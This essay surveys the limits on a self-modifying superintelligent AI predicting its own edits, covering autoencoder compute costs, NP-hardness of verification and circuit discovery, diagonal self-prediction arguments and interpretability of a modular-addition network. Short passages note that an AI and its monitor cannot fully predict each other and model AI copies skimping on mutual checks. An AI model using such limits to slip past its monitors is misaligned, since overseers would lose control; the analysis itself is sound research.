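
Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to help explain a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a list of thousands or even a million. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They cover every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights and selected layers of the one with 27 billion. Training them took more than 6 × 10^22 operations, or over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The saved activations took up 20 pebibytes of disk space. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the same work at about 15% of the computation used to train the 9-billion-weight model.

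If 15% also held for the trillion-weight network, a set of autoencoders would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as the one-in-a-billion test. This is a guess, since nobody has published such a set at this size and a more capable network may need a longer list of features. Still, it suggests that any developer who could train the network could also afford to use today's tools on it.

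The tools need more computation and storage when they have to follow a computation from layer to layer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for the newer Gemma 3 models, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion weights. The five models it covers have about 44 billion weights together, so the tools are more than 20 times as large as the networks they describe, although many of the tools are alternative versions of one another. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the computation for a simple implementation of a tool spanning many layers grows with the square of the number of layers, because the tool connects every pair. Their software skips most of the unused connections, so the computation grows roughly linearly, but the number of weights in the tool still grows with the square. They trained tools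 that span all the layers only for the two smallest models.

A self-modifying system would also have to keep its tools up to date, since each edit can change what the activations mean, but it may not have to retrain them from scratch. McDougall and colleagues adjusted their autoencoders for the original Gemma 3 models to work on the versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions. They say this usually preserves most of the features. A small weight edit should require less adjustment than that further training did.

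Autoencoders also reconstruct activations with some error and miss features that larger ones pick up, so 15% of a training run's compute yields only a partial explanation. There is no published estimate of the compute a full one would take.

### More hardware, or a smaller network

The table gives the time each brute-force task would take on the imaginary data centre, on one a million times as powerful, and on the original data centre for a network a thousand times smaller.

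| Task | Trillion weights | Trillion weights, a million times the hardware | Billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion-token test | 20 seconds | 20 microseconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Gradient on the same test | 1 minute | 60 microseconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Bounding failures at one in a billion | 17 hours | 0.06 seconds | 1 minute |
| Deleting each weight in turn | 630,000 years | 8 months | 8 months |
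| Deleting every pair | 3 × 10^17 years | 3 × 10^11 years | 3 × 10^8 years |

A superintelligent system could readily run a network its own size and use gradients to predict the effects of very small edits. With more hardware, it could also test changes to every weight individually. Testing every pair of weights would still be infeasible, and edits that improve a network usually change far more than two weights at once. To predict what any edit would do, the system would therefore need an explanation that lets it ignore nearly all the combinations. Whether such an explanation exists depends on the network rather than the hardware.

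Shrinking the network helps more than adding hardware by the same factor. The compute needed for one test grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the compute needed to test deleting each weight in turn grows with the square, and for every pair it grows with the cube. The full benefit depends on reducing the total number of weights. Many large language models already use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the trillion-weight network used 50 billion at a time, each test would take a twentieth of the compute, but there would still be a trillion weights to delete.

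A network in which 99% of the weights are exactly zero would be easier to survey. With 10 billion weights left and software that skips the zeros, the survey of single weights would take about 63 years on the original data centre, or under eight months on a hundred of them. The survey of pairs would still take 300 billion years on one data centre. The network might also be less capable than the dense one, so the system could lose some of its intelligence by making itself easier to understand.

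Testing every weight takes longer as the system grows. If the system gets ten times the hardware and uses it to run a network with ten times as many weights, a billion-token test takes as long as before. Repeating that test with each weight deleted in turn takes ten times as long, and repeating it for every pair of weights takes a hundred times as long.

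## Which questions about a network are provably hard

A clever method can sometimes replace an enormous search, as the backward pass does when it computes the slopes for a trillion weights at once. Complexity theory studies when no such method can exist. Its theorems cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so any limits they prove would apply to a superintelligence too.

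### Easy to check, hard to solve

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* can each be true or false, and three conditions must all hold:

- *a*, or *b*, or *c*
- not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*
- not *a*, or *b*, or not *c*

Making *a* and *c* true and *b* false breaks the third condition, but making all three true satisfies every condition. Three variables have only eight combinations, but each new variable doubles the number, so 300 variables have about 2 × 10^90. This problem is called 3-SAT. No known method solves every case quickly, but checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the conditions.

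A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists count such methods as quick. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. At the start of December 2026, no one had settled whether it has a polynomial-time method, which is the P versus NP question.

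One bad prompt is an easily checked proof that a network can misbehave, but there may be no short proof that no bad prompt exists. Problems where a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no", such as whether a network is free of bad prompts, make up the class coNP.

### Undecidable questions

Some questions about programs are worse than NP-hard, because no algorithm can answer them in any amount of time. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is sorting lists correctly. For any program *P*, one can write a second program that runs *P* and then sorts a list. The second program sorts lists only if *P* stops, so a perfect checker for sorting programs would also solve Turing's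 problem.

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a neural network, because it concerns programs that may run forever on inputs of any length. A forward pass always finishes after a number of steps fixed in advance, and a language model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible prompts. Any question about the model's outputs on prompts of 1,000 fragments is therefore decidable, because an algorithm could run all 10^4,699 of them, although doing so would be completely impractical.

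Undecidability returns if the network can use unlimited storage. A suitable language model with unlimited external memory could run any program, as Turing's universal machine does with its tape. No algorithm could then decide, for every such model and every initial state of its memory, whether the model will ever delete a certain file. A tool that runs code has the same effect if nothing limits the tool's memory or running time.

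Real agents have finite storage. An agent with 2 terabytes of storage and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, but it has so many possible states that waiting for this is impractical. Limiting the question to a fixed number of steps helps more. Whether an agent will delete the file within its first million steps is decidable, and for one starting state, running a copy for a million steps gives the answer. The practical limits on predicting a network therefore come mostly from questions that are decidable but may take too long to answer.

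### Checking a property of a network

ReLU networks are networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input that satisfies every constraint in a given list. The constraints are linear and apply to the network's inputs and outputs, such as "the first input is at least 5" and "the second output is larger than the first".

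Membership in NP is the easy half, since one forward pass checks a proposed input. For the other half, they showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. For each condition, the network adds up its three terms and computes

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

This gives 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds the results. In the example above, setting *a* and *c* to 1 and *b* to 0 gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and setting all three to 1 gives 3. The network can therefore output 3 if and only if the conditions have a solution.

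The inputs must not take values between 0 and 1, or the network could output 3 without a real solution. Katz and colleagues' printed formula for excluding these values allows 0.5, but this is easy to fix. For example, *x* − 2 max(0, *x* − ½) is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, so the constraints can require it to be zero for every input.

A small addition extends the result to weight edits. Another neuron computes max(0, total − 2), which is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and connects to the output through a weight of zero. The network then outputs 0 on every input. Changing that weight from 0 to 1 affects the output on some input of zeros and ones only if the conditions have a solution. Deciding whether an edit to a single weight will ever change the output is therefore NP-hard in general.

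In practice, Katz and colleagues did much better than one might expect from the theorem. They tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 neurons that can be on or off, which gives up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex at first lets neurons break the on-or-off rule, repairs violations as it goes, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Many neurons never needed a split. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer.

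### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

A verifier handles one question at a time, so a system that must forecast the effects of many edits would benefit from finding the circuits behind its behaviours. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are. They treated a circuit as a set of neurons in a plain stack of layers, a structure that is also part of every standard language model.

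A circuit is called sufficient if it still gives the network's output when every neuron outside it is switched off. It can be sufficient locally, for a given input, or globally, for all possible inputs. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the useful question is whether a small one exists.

A circuit can be small in more than one way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. One component outputs *x*₂, two output *x*₁, two output 1 when the inputs differ, and one always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output always equals *x*₂.

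- The component that copies *x*₂ is a sufficient circuit by itself, and no circuit is smaller.
- One copy of *x*₁ and one "inputs differ" component are also sufficient together. This circuit is minimal, because no smaller part of it would do, though it is twice the smallest size.
- The copy of *x*₂ with both copies of *x*₁ looks minimal if one removes components singly, since each removal breaks it. Removing both copies of *x*₁ at once does no harm.
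- The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit. At least one of them is known to be essential, but the rest may be padding.

The table gives the main results of Adolfi and colleagues.

| Task | On a given input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| Find at most *u* neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
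| Confirm that deleting up to *k* neurons from a chosen set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits up to a given size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding a globally sufficient circuit is harder because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. The check must show that the circuit and the network agree on every possible input. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

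Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard in general. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in size. The same assumptions rule out randomised methods that almost always succeed. Keeping the network shallow or looking only for tiny circuits doesn't help either. A network of a million neurons has about 3 × 10^53 sets of ten neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues found no general way to stop the search from growing like this as the circuit gets larger.

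Some of these questions are easy, or become manageable when restricted. Checking that deletions from a chosen set of neurons are harmless is manageable if the set is small, because 20 neurons have only about a million subsets. It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one list and weakly to every example in another. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is the easiest of these problems. Deleting all the neurons one by one, in any order, takes the network from the right output to the wrong one unless the behaviour is trivial, so at some point a single deletion must break it. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 forward passes for a million neurons.

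A circuit found this quickly may include hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular circuit-finding tools, which delete one component at a time if the output hardly changes, mainly find quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits often fail on new inputs and contain unnecessary parts. This is a serious weakness for self-modification, because a system that has identified one essential neuron among many unnecessary ones could break the behaviour by removing that neuron but would have little information about how to improve it.

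### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can still find good circuits for particular networks and prove properties of them. Hadad and colleagues join a network to a copy of a proposed circuit, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region of inputs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier confirms that the remaining components still match the full network within that tolerance.

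They tried this on four image networks with between 8 and 72 components. Each component was a neuron or a filter (a group of weights that looks for one pattern across an image). For the largest network, which classifies small colour photographs, finding one circuit took about 50 minutes on average. The usual approach, which tests the match only on sample images, took a quarter of a second and produced circuits of similar size, but only 46.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. For the smallest network, which estimates the position of a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5% did. The slower method guarantees that its circuits stay within the tolerance, and all of them did.

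The region in each of these tests consisted of small neighbourhoods around three images. A circuit could match the network perfectly there but not elsewhere, so the guarantee is much narrower than the global sufficiency in the table.

In the toy network, adding one copy of *x*₁ to a correct circuit breaks it, so removing components one at a time can get stuck before reaching a minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues also proved that, under some further conditions, adding components never breaks a circuit that passes a stricter test, which also varies the activations outside the circuit. Removing components one at a time then leads to a minimal circuit with one verifier query per component, though each query can still be hard.

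*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger networks, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights, but its guarantee is quite different. Circuit-finding methods start from a set of examples of a behaviour, and changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues run the circuit-finding method 1,000 times, randomly deleting examples from the original set each time, and keep only the components that nearly all the runs include. With 99.9% confidence, each kept component would stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples. The limit in their main image tests was one addition, deletion or replacement, though it reached 59 with larger sets of examples.

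This makes the circuits more stable and often much smaller. On one GPT-2 task, the certified circuit used about 1% of the network's connections and got every test right, while the uncertified one needed 4%. But a stable circuit need not match the network. On a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits, each tested on its own class of object, were right 94% of the time. So the circuits and the full network must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The circuits' higher accuracy may be useful for detecting objects, but a system that used them to predict its own behaviour would have been wrong on those images.

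| | Hadad and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest networks | 72 filters | ResNet-101, GPT-2 Small |
| What is guaranteed | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | The same components stay in the circuit |
| Against which changes | Small changes to a few given inputs | A few changes to the set of examples |

### What hardness means for a superintelligence

If P ≠ NP, no system has a polynomial-time method that answers the question Katz and colleagues studied for every network. This holds however intelligent the system is, and even if it runs a billion copies of itself, because the copies together are still running an algorithm. The argument is valid, but it depends on an unproved assumption, and it applies to methods that must work for every network, while the system only has to understand its own.

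Most experts believe the assumption. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. He raised it a little when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. That theorem shows that computing a certain formula, the permanent, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Counting problems such as the one in the table are closely related to the permanent, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether ordinary computers can solve these problems in polynomial time.

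So a superintelligence might find better algorithms than anyone expects, but the gains may be small. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two decades-old assumptions, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one takes about *n*^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, this saves about 2% on a list of a trillion numbers. Halving the time would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The other assumption concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

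Bigger mathematical breakthroughs are possible, but a superintelligence can't count on one to make its own weights readable. Suppose the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem with *n* variables grew as 2^√*n*, which is slower than exponential growth. A problem with 300 variables would take only about 160,000 steps, but one with a billion would take about 10^9,500. Even a proof that P = NP might yield a method that takes *n*^10 steps, or 10^120 for a problem of size one trillion.

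A superintelligent system has a better chance with typical networks than with worst cases. The proofs use networks built specially to contain difficult 3-SAT problems, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Similarly, finding the best weights for a set of data is NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent regularly finds very good ones. 3-SAT solvers can handle many large problems from industry, and Reluplex has verified properties of networks with 2^300 potential cases.

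Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Circuit-finding methods often disagree, and the circuits they find often fail outside the examples used to find them. This evidence seems weaker to me than they suggest, because it shows the limits of current methods, not of the best possible ones.

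Some parts of a trained network could still be hard for anyone to analyse, for example if the network had learned to compute the hash function SHA-256, which scrambles its input. A superintelligence would probably contain some computations like this and many that are easier to explain. The theorems don't establish the proportion of each, which can be measured only by studying real networks.

A system that edits itself can also partly choose which questions it has to answer. Programmers can't tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, but they can write a loop that clearly stops after ten rounds. Similarly, a system could reject any edit whose effects it couldn't work out, or train a replacement with a structure that makes the questions easier. It would lose some good edits and might have to accept a less capable network.

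## Why a system cannot always predict its own next output

A system that learns a forecast of its own behaviour can respond by doing something else, whereas the answer to a 3-SAT problem stays the same whatever anyone predicts. Some forecasts are therefore impossible to get right, even with unlimited computing power.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose an agent has to print either "yes" or "no". A predictor, which can be any program, examines the agent's weights and code and announces which word the agent will print. The agent reads the announcement and prints the other word, so the prediction is wrong however sophisticated the predictor is.

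A diagonal argument proves that a predictor must be wrong in some case by making the outcome depend on the prediction. Here, an agent does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. Nobody has to tell the agent the forecast, because it can contain a copy of the predictor and run it on the agent's own description, which it can obtain by the same method as a quine (a program that prints its own source code). The predictor only has to finish before the agent must answer. Choosing the forecast by coin toss wouldn't help the predictor, since the agent would wait for the result and contradict it.

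The argument proves that no predictor is right in every arrangement where the agent can learn the forecast and act on it. For any given predictor, one can construct an agent that defeats it, but someone else could still predict that agent every time by working out what the predictor will announce and keeping their own forecast secret.

The argument also does not show how often prediction fails. A system might correctly predict its own output on every input it receives in practice, and fail only on inputs designed to defeat it. If it is allowed to answer "I don't know", it can avoid ever being wrong, but it will leave some questions unanswered.

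### From Popper to Lloyd

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future behaviour, even if the world strictly followed Newton's laws. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) connects Popper's argument with Gödel's paradoxes. Popper's argument applies to a machine that must answer every question about its own future, including questions about answers it has not yet given.

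In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, considered a person who hears a forecast of their own choice. He assumed that any change in a person's beliefs changes the state of their brain, so a forecast based on the earlier state may stop being accurate once the person believes it. An onlooker who keeps the forecast secret can still be right. MacKay concluded that a choice can be logically open for the person making it even if the brain is a deterministic machine.

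*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a version that doesn't depend on brains, programs or even the order of events. It starts from the set of all histories the universe could have. In each history, a device has a setup *X*, such as the program and data in a computer, and a conclusion *Y*, which is "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees that *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ. For example, to infer tomorrow's temperature, a weather computer needs one setup that correctly answers "Will it be 10 degrees?", another for 11 degrees, and so on.

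Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. One of the questions is then "Is your conclusion 'no'?" To answer correctly, the device would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no". This is impossible, so no device can infer itself, whatever its computing power.

Two devices cannot infer each other either, if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up one device to agree with the other's conclusion and the other to disagree with the first's, which is a contradiction. Under these conditions, an AI system and the program that monitors it cannot both predict each other without error.

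Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, derives these results from the liar paradox and calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". The results apply very widely because they assume little, but the question a device cannot answer correctly may merely be about its own answer to that question. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, including another device's conclusion, there is a device that infers it.

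Lloyd's version adds a time limit. It covers every program that answers yes-or-no questions, and counts a program's answer as "no" if the program takes more than *T* steps. Lloyd numbers the programs and questions, then supposes that a general method could work out any program's answer to any question within *T* steps.

1. Write a program *G* that takes question number *k*, uses the method to find program *k*'s answer to it, and gives the opposite answer.
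2. Ignoring the moment it takes to reverse an answer, *G* also finishes within *T* steps. It is therefore one of the numbered programs, and has some number *g*.
3. On question *g*, *G* has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

So any general method must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting. Lloyd also writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but the proof establishes nothing about averages. If a program counts to a billion and then always answers "yes", anyone who reads its code can predict the answer long before it finishes.

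Lloyd's own lunches are another example. He would study the menu of a favourite restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

The limit also applies to the number of computing steps rather than the time they take. A copy of a network takes as many steps as the original, but finishes in half the time on hardware twice as fast. A system with access to a faster computer could therefore predict its next output before producing it, as long as the prediction did not change that output.

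### When a public forecast can come true

MacKay's argument seems to imply that a forecaster cannot correct for the effects of making a forecast public. Wolpert objects that a forecast can allow for the effect of someone learning it, and cites adaptive control theory, the mathematics of controllers that adjust as they learn. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had already identified, in 1954, conditions under which this works for public forecasts of things like prices, where the forecast changes what buyers and sellers do.

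Suppose a system announces what share *p* of next week's tasks its copies will double-check. The copies read the announcement, and the more checking they expect from one another, the less they do themselves. Say the share they actually check is

*f(p)* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

If the system announces 90%, the copies check only 45%. If it announces 45%, they check 67.5%. But if it announces 60%, they check 90% − 30% = 60%, and the forecast comes true. Such a value, where *f(p)* = *p*, is called a fixed point.

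Suppose a forecast *p* and the resulting outcome *f(p)* are both shares between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Then there must be a fixed point, where the outcome equals the forecast. The difference *f(p)* − *p* can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, so it must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. For several quantities at once, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point in any number of dimensions.

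This theorem does not apply to the contrary agent because the agent's response is discontinuous. Let *p* now be the announced probability that it will print "yes", and suppose it prints "yes" if *p* is below 50% and "no" otherwise. The true probability of "yes" is then 100% when *p* is below 50% and 0% otherwise, so it never equals *p*.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses partly at random, and that its probability of printing "yes" falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast *p* rises from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 50% is now correct, but it doesn't indicate which answer the agent is more likely to print.

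Finding the fixed point can also take some care. If the forecaster starts at 49% and keeps replacing the forecast with the resulting probability, the forecast goes to 55%, then 25%, then 100%, and then alternates between 0% and 100%. Repeatedly halving the gap between a forecast that is too low and one that is too high would find the fixed point.

Fixed points therefore help more with predicting averages and probabilities than with predicting a single definite output. Many questions that matter for self-modification are about averages, such as how often an edited version of the system will solve a kind of maths problem.

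There can also be more than one fixed point. If an agent always does what is forecast, "yes" and "no" are both correct forecasts, and the predictor's choice between them controls the agent rather than revealing what it would have done without a forecast.

### Recent arguments about AI

In a forum essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple algorithm can predict whether a highly intelligent system would behave safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If people had such an algorithm, the system could run it too and learn the result in advance, which would contradict that assumption.

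They acknowledge that the assumption rests on intuition and that the argument fails for probable forecasts, since people can often be fairly sure what they will decide. In some cases, even certainty is possible. If a filter blocks every command to delete files, the system can be certain that it won't issue one, whatever it decides. A safety guarantee may need only a limit on what the system can do, without a forecast of what it will think.

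Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict. The argument depends on the definition of this prediction horizon, which is the longest time for which the agent's errors stay below a tolerance δ from *every* possible starting state. The environment is chaotic, so an initial measurement error ε grows exponentially. Ganguly's formula for the resulting limit is

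*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/*C*ε)

where λ is the rate of growth and *C* is a constant. If both are 1 and the initial error is a millionth of the tolerance, forecasts last about 14 steps. Reducing the initial error to a trillionth only extends this to about 28.

The claim that the agent can't compute its own horizon has only a proof sketch. The sketch relies on the agent having to verify a statement about all times and all starting states. But many such statements are easy to prove, such as that adding zero never changes a number.

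The conclusion also does not apply to a trained network's outputs. A forward pass has a fixed length, and its weights and inputs are known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow. A weaker version of the worry does apply to long answers, because one different word near the beginning can change everything after it. A rough self-model could therefore soon go wrong where an exact copy would not.

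In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) claims that every consistent and "sufficiently expressive" finite syntactic system has a theorem it cannot produce by itself. A finite syntactic system consists of finite sets of variables, symbols, starting statements and rules for rewriting them. It is sufficiently expressive only if it can encode its own statements as numbers and form statements about what it can derive. Buono accepts that practical language models probably don't meet this condition, but argues that a model combined with a proof checker can.

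A limit of this kind for proof checkers would be unsurprising, because Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, sufficiently strong proof system leaves some statements undecided. The argument also has a technical flaw. Buono assumes that what a system can derive is decidable because the system has finitely many rules. But finitely many rules can produce infinitely many derivations, and no algorithm can determine everything that a consistent system can derive if the system can express enough arithmetic.

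Even a sound version of the argument from Gödel's theorems would not show that a network cannot predict its own outputs. If a network prints "yes" on a given prompt, a fairly weak proof system can prove that it does by working through the finite calculation. Gödel's limits matter more if an agent requires a proof that its successor reasons soundly, a case to which Löb's theorem applies.

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) examines whether a system that changes itself thoroughly remains the same system. Perrier divides a system's state into parts and defines class **A** as the systems whose updates disturb every part, meaning that picking out a part and then updating gives a different result from doing the two in the reverse order. Take a state with two parts, (3, 5), and an update that swaps them. Picking out the first part gives (3, 0), which the update turns into (0, 3).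 Updating first gives (5, 3), and picking out the first part then gives (5, 0). A class **A** system must also build its description of itself from the distinctions between these parts.

Perrier argues that superintelligence would belong to this class because a maximally adaptive system could change everything about itself, and that such a system may have no fixed feature that makes it the same system afterwards. This doesn't follow even from the definition. Suppose an update swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4. Every part changes, but the division into those two pairs stays the same.

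Whether a system keeps its identity is a separate question from whether its output is predictable, and both swaps are entirely predictable. A system can also keep its old weights on disk and compare them with the new ones, whether or not it counts as the same system. Perrier places existing self-modifying agents and methods for editing a network's knowledge outside class **A** because they leave part of the system fixed.

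*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) designs a physical experiment around the original diagonal argument. A photon passes through an interferometer, which splits its path in two and recombines it. A setting called the phase, either 0 or π, determines which of two detectors clicks. While the photon is in flight, a controller runs a predictor on a description of the whole experiment, then sets the phase so that the detector that was not predicted clicks. The predictor must finish, and the phase must settle, before the photon arrives. Wani and colleagues have not performed the experiment, and they stress that the contradiction comes from the self-reference, not from quantum randomness.

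The conclusion that a system cannot always predict its own next output requires a condition called reflective closure. Within a single run, the description of the experiment must be able to reach the predictor, and the predictor's output must be able to reach a control that affects the result. The conclusion follows wherever this condition holds, as it would for a trained network in the same position.

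A language model that can run programs could be instructed to predict its own answer and then give a different one. To make the prediction, it might run an exact copy of itself with the same instructions. That copy would run another, and so on without end. A predictor that stopped this chain at a deadline would have to guess, and the model would then give an answer that contradicted the guess.

Wani and colleagues call this a strict worst-case limit that does not prevent good predictions on ordinary inputs. To avoid it, they recommend "Gödel-safe" designs, which prevent the analysis of a run from affecting the controls of that same run. The controller can still respond to its sensors, and can record the analysis or use it to set up later runs. But it loses some flexibility, such as the ability to inspect its own queue of instructions and reschedule them as it works.

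### Studying a frozen copy

To learn what a weight edit does, a system can edit a copy of itself and choose inputs that contain no forecast of the copy's answers. It writes its forecasts where the copy can't read them, runs the copy and compares the forecasts with the answers. With the edited weights *θ* + *δ* and the input *x* fixed, *F(θ + δ, x)* has one value (or one set of probabilities, if the copy chooses its words at random), and no forecast can change it. The agent that prints the opposite of the forecast word can do so only because the forecast is part of *x*.

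Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a similar arrangement for a person. They imagine scanning a cook's brain and the rest of his flat in the evening, then locking the scan in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will make for breakfast. If nobody opens the safe until he has chosen, the forecast can't influence him, so the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect a mistake.

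The system can also easily understand the contrary agent by running a frozen copy of it, once with the forecast "yes" in its input and once with "no". The two runs show the agent's whole rule, including that no announced forecast will be right. The same method can show whether an edited version would behave differently after reading its own test results. When forecasts are longer, the system can't try every possible one, but it can still test the reports it plans to give its successor.

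If a system runs a frozen copy of itself on its present input and then reads the copy's answer, its own input now differs from the copy's, and its next output may differ too. For most tasks, this does not make the prediction wrong. For example, a system that reads its copy's answer to a sum has no reason to give a different one unless it finds a mistake.

Lloyd's time limit applies even if the copy is never given the forecast, so no general method can always predict a network in fewer steps than the network takes to run. A faster forecast has to rely on something particular about the network or the question.

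Krumm and Müller conjecture that for most programs, a universal machine can reproduce the program's outputs only through some form of step-by-step simulation, even with unlimited time. They have not proved this or settled on an exact formulation. If this held for trained networks, a system would have to simulate an edited copy of itself to get the copy's exact outputs, so it could never fully foresee them.

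However, the conjecture is about most programs, and trained networks may not be typical. It also concerns exact outputs, and an average can be easier to predict. The algorithm for random networks estimated their average output from their weights without a forward pass, although nobody knows a similar shortcut for the individual outputs.

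## How far interpretability has got with explaining whole networks

Any shortcut for predicting a trained network has to come from structure that training put into its weights. Researchers have worked out that structure almost completely in a few very small networks. The best-known one adds numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 makes 7.

### A small network explained almost completely

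Neel Nanda and colleagues published their account of this network in 2023. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer and more than 200,000 weights. During training it saw about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually learned to answer the rest as well. Nanda and colleagues found the following method in its weights:

1. The network represents each number *a* as a position on a circle, using cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113). The whole number *k* sets how many times the positions go round the circle as *a* runs through the clock.
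2. It multiplies these values for the two inputs and combines the products, which gives the position of *a + b*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a + b − c*)/113). The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.
4. It does this for five values of *k* and adds up the scores.

With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For *k* = 52, an answer that is off by 1 scores −0.97, but an answer that is off by 13 scores 0.99. For *k* = 14, the same answer scores −0.77. Only the right answer scores 1 for all five values.

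The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the part for any of the five values of *k* made the answers worse, but deleting the parts for all the other values did no harm. In this network, the positions on the circles are features, and the weights that combine them into an answer form a circuit.

A few lines are therefore enough to explain what the network does on every input. But the researchers already knew what the network was supposed to compute, they could check every possible sum, and the task has a short solution. Another team later found that networks of a slightly different design do the same sums by a different method, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

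### Features that share neurons

Nobody has a formula to look for in a language model, so researchers started by asking what individual neurons respond to. Often a neuron responded to things with no apparent connection. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

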